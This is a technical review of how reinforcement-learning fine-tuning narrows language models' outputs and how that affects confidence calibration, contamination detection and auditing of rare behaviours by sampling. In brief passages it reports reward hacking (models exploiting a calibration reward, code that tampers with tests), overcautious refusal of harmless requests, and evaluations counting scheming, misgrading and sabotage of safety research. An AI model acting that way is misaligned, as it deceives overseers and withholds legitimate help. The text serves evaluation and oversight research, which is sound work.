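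The response probabilities may also not measure what the paper says they do. The paper defines them as the product of the token probabilities, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training. For a 500-token solution, a product of 0.88 would need an average token probability of about 99.97%. The figures look more like averages over tokens, and there is no strong reason to expect such an average to equal the chance that the solution is correct.

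Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring only ranking. They trained Qwen2.5-Math models and calculated how often a right response had a higher average token probability than a wrong response to the same question. Under GRPO, this rate, called the AUC, fell steadily as accuracy improved. For the trained 7-billion-parameter model, the AUC was 0.54 on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the model's probabilities were almost useless for choosing between its answers.

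Wang and colleagues trace this to how GRPO assigns credit. Every correct response in a group gets the same advantage, however probable it already was under the model. A pair in which the correct response is already far more probable than the wrong one therefore gets as much weight as a pair in which the wrong response is more probable. They prove that optimising such an objective does not necessarily improve the ranking, and argue that in practice the model keeps sharpening easy cases, which raises the probability of wrong responses too.

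### How an update rule can cause overconfidence

Poor calibration after fine-tuning does not always come from the reward. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting one gene in a biological experiment would strongly affect a given feature of a cell. The model stated a probability $\hat{p}$ and earned $\ln \hat{p}$ if the effect occurred and $\ln(1-\hat{p})$ if it did not. This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

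GRPO gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. Two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and RLOO, gave 0.04 with the same reward and about the same accuracy. GRPO also gave 0.04 when it did not divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

To see why that step matters, suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's guesses all lie close to 0.7. Raising a guess slightly gains an amount proportional to 1/0.7 when the effect occurs and loses an amount proportional to 1/0.3 when it does not. Weighted by how often each happens, the gain and the loss cancel:

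$$0.7 \times \frac{1}{0.7} - 0.3 \times \frac{1}{0.3} = 0$$

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gain and the loss the same size, so the net effect is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and the guesses keep rising. In a simpler test with synthetic data, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO moved every prediction to the highest or lowest value available.

Removing this step does not solve the problem when the reward depends only on correctness. Wang and colleagues had already removed it from their version of GRPO, and the ranking still got worse.

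### Training for calibration

Developers can add calibration to the reward. The model states a confidence $c$ with its answer and earns $1 - k(1-c)^2$ if it is right and $-kc^2$ if it is wrong. The squared terms form the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A model with probability $p$ of being right earns, on average,

$$p - k\,p(1-p)$$

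when it states its confidence honestly. At $k = 1$ this equals $p^2$, so a better answer always earns more. At $k = 2$ it is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. For a question the model would get right 30% of the time, an honest attempt earns −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to exploit this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed. On the hardest questions, accuracy was 21.0% with a reward for correctness alone, 20.3% at $k = 1$ and 9.6% at $k = 2$. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems at $k = 2$, and on every dataset when they used the Brier score with no reward for correctness.

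Some of these models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which would score as nearly perfect on a calibration metric, so auditors should check accuracy as well as calibration. With $k = 1$, the model stayed about as accurate as with the correctness reward on most of the datasets. It was also well calibrated on the mathematics problems for which Tan and colleagues show the full calibration curve. On those problems, the correctness reward alone produced the most overconfident model.

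The $k = 1$ reward, known as RLCR, did reduce accuracy somewhat in other experiments. Ma and colleagues found that it lowered the ECE of stated confidence on their five mathematics sets from 0.372 to 0.139, but accuracy on AIME 2024 was 32.8%, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. They argue that accuracy and calibration are conflicting goals in an overconfident model. If confident responses are more often right, training for accuracy also raises confidence, which training for calibration has to lower.

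DCPO applies the correctness reward only to the answer and a separate calibration reward only to the tokens that state the model's confidence. It reached an average accuracy of 60.8% with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, improving calibration without losing accuracy.

DCPO's advantage did not carry over to experiments by Fan and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-8B but with a different training setup and more test sets. On mathematics, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.472 in the starting model, 0.199 with ordinary GRPO, 0.159 with RLCR and 0.217 with DCPO. GRPO also improved ranking, from 0.644 to 0.775, whereas Ma and colleagues saw it get worse. It is therefore still unclear how RLVR affects stated confidence, even for a single model.

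Fan and colleagues also found that models state only a few different percentages and often give the same one to right and wrong answers. When they averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one the model wrote, the GRPO-trained model's ranking score on mathematics rose to 0.864 without retraining. An auditor with access to log-probabilities can therefore recover some information that is missing from the text.

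CREDO reserves two tokens and trains their relative probability directly as the model's confidence, instead of having the model write a number. In one mathematics run, it reached 75.3% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094. When the model answered only the half of the questions on which it was most confident, 98.6% of its answers were right, compared with 92.7% for GRPO. However, outside auditors cannot see this confidence unless the developer shares it.

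Other methods use response probabilities or sample shares. CAPO, from Wang and colleagues, gives more weight to pairs of responses in which the wrong one is more probable. It raised the AUC on AIME 2025 from 0.54 to 0.79 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.63 to 0.78 for a smaller one, with accuracy similar to GRPO's or better. CAPO also filters out some misleading examples, such as correct answers to which the base model assigned very low probability. Without this filter, entropy rose gradually and accuracy stalled or fell.

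*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes a reward intended to make agreement between samples a sign of correctness again. Correct responses get a higher reward if they agree with the other responses in their group, and incorrect ones if they disagree. A model that learned this well would vary its answers mainly when it was wrong.

A model can also express its uncertainty in a single response. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to list several answers at once. One version also gives a confidence for each answer, such as tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses, one response with three answers contained 0.79 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.62 across three separate samples from an ordinary RLVR model. The single response used 677 tokens, and the three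 samples used 1,191.

However, the first diagnosis was right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for the ordinary model. The ordinary model also dropped to 42% when Puri and colleagues asked it for three answers, so the format rather than the training may have caused the drop. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the first answer rose from 29% to 49%. An auditor of such a model has to look for uncertainty within each list of answers as well as in how the samples vary.

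### Whether low entropy causes miscalibration

When confidence is measured as the share of samples that give the same answer, its link to entropy is partly a matter of definition. In the yes-or-no example, the entropy of the answer falls from 0.61 nats to zero as the share of "yes" samples rises from 70% to 100%, although "yes" is right no more often than before. If entropy falls only because the wording varies less, the sample shares stay the same.

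The entropy bonus experiment by Jin and colleagues is the best evidence that lower entropy helps cause overconfidence, because changing one setting changed both. But the bonus also changes the training objective, and the researchers claim only a potential correlation. The success of a temperature of 2.5 in the early RLHF study also suggests that the miscalibration there came mostly from too much sharpening. However, temperature cannot change which option is most likely, so it would not help a model that had learned to prefer wrong answers.

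Low entropy does not by itself make a model miscalibrated. A forecaster that writes "70%" every time has zero entropy, but it is calibrated if 70% of the events it forecasts happen. In the gene experiments, the overconfident and calibrated models trained on the same reward, and their calibration differed because of how GRPO scaled its updates.

A reward for correctness alone most likely drives both effects, since it favours the most promising answer and does not reward the model for preserving its uncertainty. The algorithm and the entropy settings then determine how severe the effects are. Stated confidence has no fixed relationship with entropy, so an auditor has to compare it with accuracy on the kind of question that matters. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the stated confidence of GRPO models on mathematics had an ECE of 0.199 after training on mathematics and 0.335 after training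 on code.

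## Whether a narrower model is easier to predict

An auditor may not need to trust a model's confidence if a few samples are enough to predict its behaviour. A few samples should be enough for a narrower model, because its typical behaviour shows up quickly, decoding settings should matter less, and strange outputs should be less frequent. The evidence for these points is fairly good when an auditor repeatedly samples the same familiar prompt, but much weaker for new prompts. A narrower model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

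### Fewer samples for typical behaviour

If a model shows a behaviour with probability $p$ on some prompt, the share of $n$ independent samples that show it has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 samples, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.05 for a behaviour that occurs half the time and 0.014 for one that occurs 98% of the time. An auditor who can accept a standard error of 0.05 needs 100 samples in the first case and about 8 in the second.

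The saving in samples applies only to the common behaviour. The model does something else 2% of the time, and an error of 1.4 percentage points is 70% of that rate. So 100 samples are plenty for describing what the model usually does, but give only a rough estimate of how often it does anything else.

Yang and colleagues measured the gain in stability on science exam questions. They drew 200 answers per question and calculated how much the score varied between random subsets. For single answers, the standard deviation was 27.8 points for base Llama-3-70B, 16.4 for the Instruct version and 14.3 for a version fine-tuned on long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. With majority votes over 16 answers, the figures were 9.2, 5.1 and 3.2.

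The ranking matches the models' branching factors, which were 1.31, 1.28 and 1.23, but the branching factor is an unreliable predictor across model sizes. An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same kind of reasoning also had a branching factor of 1.23, yet its standard deviation for single answers was 27.1, nearly twice the larger model's.

### Fewer strange outputs

A small change in the probability of odd tokens has a large effect on long replies. If each token had a 1% chance of sending a reply off course, only 13% of 200-token replies would stay on course. Fine-tuning that cut the chance to 0.1% would raise that share to 82%.

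Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that mode collapse "might even be a desirable property from a safety perspective". Their argument is about models meant to predict what humans would write, and it depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Pretraining minimises the divergence from the human distribution $H$ to the model $M$, which penalises a model heavily for giving low probability to something people say, but much less for saying things nobody would say. If human approval measures how likely a person would be to say something, RLHF minimises the divergence in the opposite direction.

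Suppose people answer a question with A half the time and B half the time, and never with C. A wide model answers A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. A narrow model always answers A.

| | $D_{\text{KL}}(H \,\Vert\, M)$, as in pretraining | $D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\Vert\, H)$, as in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Wide model | 0.11 nats | infinite |
| Narrow model | infinite | 0.69 nats |

Pretraining favours the wide model, even though one in ten of its answers is something no person would say. The narrow model never gives such an answer, and RLHF favours it even though it no longer gives one of the good answers.

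This argument is reasonable for a model that imitates people, but it does not carry over easily to audits in general. It assumes that raters approve only of what they should. If they also reward confident falsehoods, the same pressure can make a falsehood the model's usual answer. Hubinger and colleagues themselves give the example of a model that became so cautious in training that it refuses harmless requests.

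They also saw mode collapse as a possible warning that real models depart from theory in other ways that matter more for safety. Under Korbak and Perez's theory, a model trained with a KL penalty should keep several equally good kinds of answer, but real models often don't.

### Decoding settings and unexpected context

Truncation and temperature have little effect when only one or two tokens are plausible at each step. Yang and colleagues tested this by changing the settings for models that reasoned through science exam questions before answering. The table compares the default settings with the ones that gave the lowest accuracy.

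| Model | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.9 | Temperature 1.0, no truncation | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B (base) | 78.0% | 63.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.0% | 50.5% | 19.8% |
| Llama-8B fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 66.3% | 59.7% | 10.0% |

In both sizes, the fine-tuned models lost less accuracy than the base model. The paper describes the change as typically less than 10% for aligned models, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost about as much as the 70-billion-parameter base model. An auditor who tested it at a temperature other than the one used in deployment would misjudge the deployed product's accuracy.

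Accuracy is also an average over many answers, so it can stay stable while a rare behaviour appears or disappears. In the refusal example, moderate settings removed the 6% of replies that began with "Sure" and left the usual refusals in place.

Unexpected context can also reverse some of the narrowing. Random tokens in the middle of a response widened the model's options again, and Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. They gave models a task, a description of the environment and a partly completed plan, followed by a message about what had just happened. The message reported that everything had gone as expected (the control), reported an event that ruined part of the plan, or contained random noise. The disruptive event and the noise both raised the branching factor at the next step, although less so in heavily aligned models.

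The branching factor also sometimes rose when a prompt contained more information, possibly because lists of forbidden words are hard to process.

This matters most for models that act as agents, since they keep receiving new information from tools and websites. An auditor who measures low entropy at the start of a task can't assume it will stay low once something goes wrong. If the branching factor is higher in those situations, the auditor needs more samples from them, whether or not the extra options are harmful.

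### Repeatability on one prompt

Low entropy makes a model repeatable, which is only part of being predictable. Let $r(x)$ be the behaviour probability on prompt $x$. If an auditor draws $n$ prompts at random and takes $m$ samples from each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\text{Var}_x[r(x)]}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[r(x)(1-r(x))]}{nm}$$

The first term comes from differences between prompts, so narrowing a model's answers to each prompt shrinks only the second.

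Suppose two hypothetical models each refuse half of all requests. The first refuses every request with probability 0.5, while the second always refuses half of the requests and always complies with the rest. If an auditor samples one request 100 times, the estimated refusal rate has a standard error of 0.05 for the first model. The second model gives the same result every time, so the auditor estimates a refusal rate of either 0 or 100% and is wrong by 50 percentage points. If the auditor instead samples 100 requests once each, the standard error is 0.05 for both models. An auditor who sees the second model respond the same way every time to the first request could easily stop too early.

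Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measured how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from rewording the question. They compared the base and Chat versions of Llama 2 7B, taking 12 answers per question. On one dataset, with two wordings and six answers to each, differences between wordings accounted for 32.1% of the variation in the Chat model's answers and 25.5% in the base model's. A model whose answers did not depend on wording would still score about 16.7%, because averages over six answers differ by chance.

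The Chat model's share could be higher because fine-tuning reduced the variation among answers to the same wording, even if the model did not react more strongly to changes in wording. With six wordings and two answers to each, the gap between the models almost disappeared (54.6% versus 53.4%).

Cox and colleagues used the variation among 12 answers to predict a model's errors. For the Chat model, drawing those answers from six wordings of a question instead of one still raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.731. The base model's AUROC was about 0.78 either way. These are small, old models, but the result fits the formula above. Once a model's answers have stopped varying, an auditor with a fixed budget should usually use it on new prompts.

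### Rigid answers as a trace of training data

Unusually uniform answers may help auditors find out what a developer trained a model on. This matters because a high benchmark score means little if the benchmark's questions were in the training data. Jin and colleagues found that RLVR reduced entropy more on prompts that resembled the training problems, and it might have the same effect on the training problems themselves.

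Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, used this idea to build a detector that needs only sampled text. It draws 32 answers to a question and finds the distance from each answer to its closest match among the others. The distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The detector averages the ten smallest distances. A low average means that at least some of the answers are nearly identical.

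Across eight models, the detector distinguished training questions from unseen ones with an average AUC of 0.70 (range 0.57 to 0.80). The best competing method, which uses the probability the model assigns to the text, averaged 0.60. Rewording the training questions lowered the new detector's AUC only from 0.72 to 0.71 on one model. The detector also identified questions used to train a student model on a teacher model's answers, with an AUC of 0.76.

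To see where the signal comes from, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and counted the three-word sequences of mathematical reasoning that recurred across its answers to the same question. After 50 steps, they found 856 for training questions and 840 for unseen ones. After 200 steps, they found 4,673 and 3,476. Answers to unseen questions also became more rigid, but less so, and the detector depends on that difference.

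The tests on publicly released models compared questions from the models' own training sets with unseen questions, most of which came from competitions and other difficult collections. This is a weakness because harder questions might produce more varied answers even if the model had never trained on either set.

In four controlled tests with logic puzzles, the seen and unseen questions were more alike, and the AUC still averaged 0.68, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole signal. But each test used only about 100 puzzles, and the lowest AUC, 0.57, could be due to chance.

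*Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) proposed detecting contamination by asking a model for an alternative solution and comparing token entropy along the two. That method averaged 0.51 in the eight tests by Zhang and colleagues, which is no better than guessing, although it reached 0.75 on mathematics questions for another model. *LaRA* (2026) also concludes that likelihood and entropy become unreliable after reinforcement learning. It reports better detection from a model's internal representations, but an auditor would need the weights to use them.

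Reinforcement learning can even hide contamination from an earlier stage. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers included benchmark questions in the SFT data and then trained the models with GRPO. After at most 156 GRPO steps, every detector they tested was less accurate on every benchmark. An auditor therefore can't treat varied answers as evidence that a model never trained on a question.

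Rigidity is still a useful clue, especially for an auditor with no access to log-probabilities, but it is too weak to prove that a developer trained on a particular question. Comparing rigidity across a whole benchmark with rigidity on new questions of similar difficulty would be more convincing. Sampling at a higher temperature would also help, since Zhang and colleagues found that it strengthens the signal.

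### When every sample gives the same answer

Many methods for catching errors, including semantic entropy, rely on a model's answers varying when they are likely to be wrong. This works well in base models that answer directly, where Nakkiran and colleagues found that the share of samples that agree is usually close to the chance that they are right. But *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if every sample gives the same wrong answer, semantic entropy marks that answer as reliable.

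In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) measured how often a model's sampled answers to the same question all agree. The main experiment sampled ten answers at temperature 1.0 for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single cluster, which Liu treats as a single meaning.

On those questions, semantic entropy cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, because with one cluster the entropy is zero either way. Every comparison is a tie, which counts as half a success, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. The 40% is an empirical finding, but the AUROC of 0.5 follows from the definition and would hold for any score based only on the number and sizes of the clusters.

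Token entropy was still weakly predictive on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603. A model's token probabilities can be spread out even when it reaches the same answer each time. An auditor can compute token entropy from a single answer but needs access to log-probabilities.

The loss from agreement among answers was smaller than the 40% figure suggests, because disagreement was a poor guide to errors on TruthfulQA even when the answers varied. On those questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.572, compared with 0.587 for token entropy. Another model judged which answers were right, and it matched the dataset's reference answers only 77% of the time, which probably pushed all of these scores towards 0.5.

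Results also depend on the task. On school mathematics problems, Liu found that the highest token entropy in an answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.724. Keeping only the half of the answers with the lowest entropy raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. But answer length predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.849, and entropy added almost nothing once Liu took length into account.

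### How much the agreement depends on the model and the method

Liu compared several models on the first 200 questions. Zephyr is a version of Mistral-7B trained with SFT and DPO, and the Tülu 3 model went through SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Model | Questions with one cluster | Average clusters in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 1.0% | 9.26 |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 28.5% | 3.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.5% | 7.27 |
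| Zephyr | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1.0% | 7.87 |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | 0.5% | 9.31 |

The results for the two Qwen models are good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model's answers far more uniform, but the results for the other models show that it doesn't always do so. An auditor who treats disagreement between a model's samples as a warning sign could lose that sign on more than a quarter of the questions with one model and on almost none with another.

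*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) provides separate evidence that model families differ. Researchers asked models to choose randomly according to a stated distribution and measured the total variation distance between that distribution and the models' choices. For example, a model that picks heads 80% of the time when asked for a fair coin has a distance of 0.3. Fine-tuning increased the average distance by 0.15 for a Llama model, 0.26 for a Mistral model and 0.34 for a Qwen model. The effect was largest for Qwen, as in Liu's table, but it was larger for Mistral than for Llama, which reverses Liu's order. The results are also a reason to sample a model instead of asking it how it would behave.

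The evidence about which training stage causes the agreement is weaker. Liu attributes it to DPO because the share of single-cluster questions in the Zephyr series rose from zero in the base model to 1.5% (3 of 200 questions) after SFT and 4.0% (8 questions) after DPO. But the average number of clusters fell about as much after SFT (from 9.28 to 8.63) as after DPO (from 8.63 to 8.01). In the Tülu 3 series, the average rose slightly after SFT.

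Yang and colleagues found a larger effect from SFT in another series of models. On story writing, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO then reduced it to 2.17.

Liu also argues that fine-tuning destroys variety between answers while leaving much of the token entropy intact. The Zephyr figures do not support this well, because token entropy fell by 34% from the base model to the final one, from 1.175 to 0.776 nats, while the average number of clusters fell by 14%.

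The biggest uncertainty is how to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Liu's main method puts two answers in the same cluster if they share at least 40% of their pairs of adjacent characters. "The seeds are safe to eat" and "the seeds are not safe to eat" would count as the same answer, while two very different wordings of the same fact would not. On a set of 200 questions, this method put all of Qwen3-14B's answers in one cluster for 28.5% of the questions, but checking whether the answers entailed each other did so for only 6% to 9%. Entailment is a strict test, because two answers that agree on the main point can fail it by adding different details.

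Clustering by embeddings gave much higher rates, with all ten answers in one cluster for 79% of the full set of questions. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the rate was 1.0% by character overlap, but 78% and 92% by two embedding models on a set of 50 questions. The numbers of clusters the two embedding models found for each question were almost uncorrelated. Liu takes this as a sign that the overall result is robust, but it could equally mean that at least one of the models was measuring something other than meaning.

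The single-cluster rate also depends on the limit on answer length. The main experiment cut answers off at 40 tokens, which leaves little room for them to differ. On 50 questions with Qwen3-14B, the rate was 32% at 40 tokens, 10% at 100 and 8% at 200. Temperature had less effect. In a test with five answers per question, the rate fell from 62% at temperature 0.3 to 38% at 1.5, so an auditor can't restore the lost disagreement just by raising the temperature.

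Liu suggests distrusting methods based on disagreement when the answers to more than 5% of questions form a single cluster. This is a sensible check, but the threshold means little without a fixed clustering method and answer length. Even the models with the most varied answers in the table might fail it if the answers are clustered by embeddings.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had already found the same blind spot with a stricter test of agreement. It counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy detected other errors well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but scored only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. Scores can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes vary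 a little, which makes them look less reliable than errors that never vary.

In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. A larger model's errors are therefore more likely to be ones that repeated sampling misses. All of these models were fine-tuned, so the comparison does not show whether fine-tuning caused the self-consistent errors.

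Token probabilities also detected self-consistent errors poorly, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.63. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations scored 0.75 to 0.86 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset.

Another model can often catch these errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. To use this difference, Tan and colleagues had a second model process the first model's answers and trained a classifier on the second model's activations. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier based only on Llama-3.1-70B's activations reached an AUROC of 0.874, compared with 0.825 for one based on Qwen's own. An auditor who sees only text could therefore do the same with an open-weight model, but would need questions with known answers to train the classifier. This method would probably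 work less well on popular misconceptions, which different models can learn from the same sources.

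## Why low entropy does not rule out rare behaviours

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time, an auditor can check that answer against another source, but the auditor will usually not see a behaviour that appears in one reply out of 10,000. A model with low entropy can still have many such behaviours, because entropy is an average over everything the model might output, and rare outputs contribute very little to it.

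### How little a rare event adds to entropy

If a reply shows some behaviour with probability $p$, the uncertainty about whether it will do so has an entropy of

$$h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Uncertainty about whether a one-in-10,000 behaviour occurs adds about 0.001 nats of entropy. That is less than 0.01% of the 18.2 nats of whole-response entropy in the earlier example of a 100-token reply with a branching factor of 1.2. If replies with and without the behaviour are otherwise equally varied, removing the behaviour would lower entropy by 0.001 nats, and making it ten times as common would raise entropy by 0.007 nats.

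Changes this small are hard to measure. Suppose the surprise of a reply, $-\ln P(y)$, has a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average over $n$ replies has a standard error of $3/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to 0.001 nats at 9 million replies. The auditor would need only about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour itself.

Entropy would have to be extremely low to rule out a rare behaviour. Whether a reply shows a behaviour depends only on the reply, so the entropy of whether the behaviour occurs, $h(p)$, cannot exceed the whole-response entropy. If the whole-response entropy were below 0.001 nats, every behaviour would occur either in fewer than one reply in 10,000 or in nearly all of them. Real models have much higher entropy. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the lowest final token entropy was about 0.015 nats, which adds up to 3 nats over a 200-token reply, or about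 3,000 times that threshold.

### Three outcomes for the same rare response

Entropy can fall sharply during reinforcement learning whether a rare response becomes rarer or more common. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a prompt. It gives A, a good answer, 60% of the time, B, a poor answer, 39% of the time, and C, an undesired response, 1% of the time. A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.25$, A's weight before rescaling grows by a factor of $e^4$, or about 55, while B's stays the same. The table shows the optimum for three different rewards for C.

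| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.72 nats |
| C earns 0 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.03% | 0.07 nats |
| C earns 1 | 97.2% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.15 nats |
| C earns 1.2 | 95.3% | 1.1% | 3.5% | 0.21 nats |

Entropy falls by at least 70% in all three cases, but C becomes 33 times rarer if it gets no reward and three and a half times as common if it gets slightly more reward than the good answer. In practice, a program that checks code might give full marks to a solution that tampers with the tests, and human raters might slightly prefer a flattering falsehood to the truth.

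In this table, entropy is lowest where C is rarest, but an auditor cannot judge the risk from the exact entropy figure because the probability of B affects it too. A model that gave A 96.7% of the time, B 3.25% and C 0.03% would also have an entropy of 0.15 nats, although C would be 54 times less likely than in the table's model with that entropy.

The table assumes that training reaches its optimum. In practice, reinforcement learning acts only on responses that the model samples, so the pressure against C weakens as C becomes rarer. With 16 responses per prompt, C appears in about 15% of groups when its probability is 1%, but in only 0.5% of groups when its probability is 0.03%. Training that penalises an undesired response is therefore likely to make it rarer without eliminating it.

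### What a count of zero rules out

If a behaviour has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit on the rate after a count of zero:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. It works well for more than about 30 samples. After 1,000 clean samples, the 95% upper limit is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The true rate could be just below 0.3% or a billion times smaller, so the limit is not an estimate of it.

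Before training, an auditor in the example needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing C. If C earns no reward, training makes it about 33 times rarer, so the auditor then needs nearly 10,000 samples for the same chance, and would have only a 9% chance of seeing C with 300. Training also reduces the total harm, because C responses fall from 10,000 to about 300 over a million queries.

That is a good trade for users, and it doesn't make every audit harder. An auditor who only wants to show that C occurs in fewer than one reply in 1,000 needs about 3,000 clean replies, whatever the model's entropy. Suppression does make it harder for an auditor to see what the behaviour looks like or measure how common it is. It also matters for behaviours so serious that even a tiny rate is unacceptable, because ruling out a rate of one in 10 million by sampling would take 30 million clean replies.

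Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes many more samples than seeing it once. Keeping the standard error to 10% of a small rate requires about 100 occurrences, by the formula given earlier. For C, that means 10,000 samples before training and about 330,000 afterwards.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write code that compares two secret passwords safely. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, because the time this test takes can leak information about the secret. In 2,000 samples, typically neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed. That puts an upper limit of 0.15% on each model's failure rate but does not show whether fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand samples to confirm that failures had become rarer.

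Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the same point about much smaller probabilities. If a behaviour is far rarer than one in $n$, the count is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$. They used greedy decoding and randomly generated prompts, so their probabilities measure how often a random prompt triggers a given output. To get reference values for outputs with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts, which was practical only because the models were tiny, with at most four layers.

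As with typical behaviour, an auditor who samples a thousand replies to one prompt can put an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt only, and rewording the request may change the rate greatly. Sampling one reply to each of 1,000 prompts gives an upper limit on the average rate, provided the auditor draws the prompts at random from the kind of use that matters. Even then, if the model failed every time on one prompt in 5,000, the auditor would have an 82% chance of missing it.

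A judge, either a person or a program, also has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. If the judge notices only half of all cases, the upper limit doubles to $6/n$.

### Behaviours that nobody thought to look for

The rule of three applies to a behaviour that the auditor has defined in advance. The Good–Turing estimate, which the earlier discussion of entropy used to correct for unseen meanings, can give some warning of other behaviours. Suppose the auditor sorts replies into kinds, and kind $k$ has probability $p_k$. After $n$ samples, the expected total probability of the kinds that have not appeared is

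$$\sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

The expected number of kinds that have appeared exactly once is

$$\sum_k n\,p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

The second sum divided by $n$ is almost equal to the first, so the share of samples whose kind appeared only once estimates the chance that the next reply will be of a new kind.

Suppression makes this warning less useful. If a base model gives one common kind of reply 90% of the time and 100 rare kinds 0.1% of the time each, about nine of the rare kinds will appear exactly once in 100 samples. The estimate of the unseen probability will then be around 9%, close to the truth. If fine-tuning cuts each rare kind to 0.003%, or 0.3% in total, three quarters of audits with 100 samples will find none of them and estimate the unseen probability as zero. Most of the others will find one and estimate it as 1%. The estimates are still about right on average, but no single audit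 gives a good one.

As with semantic entropy, the result depends on how the auditor groups the replies. If the auditor counts every wording as a separate kind of reply, the estimate for long replies will be close to 100%, which is correct but useless.

### Zero counts in published safety evaluations

Developers often report that a test found no cases of some behaviour, and the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often that behaviour could still occur. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests for a model released in September 2026, contains two zero counts with known sample sizes. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* that it found no unprompted sabotage by any of four Claude models. Reichherzer and colleagues cite another zero count, from a study of training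 against scheming. The upper limits in the table are calculated from the sample sizes.

| Behaviour with a count of zero | Model | Runs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan | GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 | 1 in 18,000 |
| False data labels, after a warning about the harm they cause | GPT-6 Astra | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Misgrading | o4-mini after anti-scheming training | 2,800 | 1 in 930 |
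| Unprompted sabotage of safety research | Each of four Claude models | 297 | 1 in 100 |

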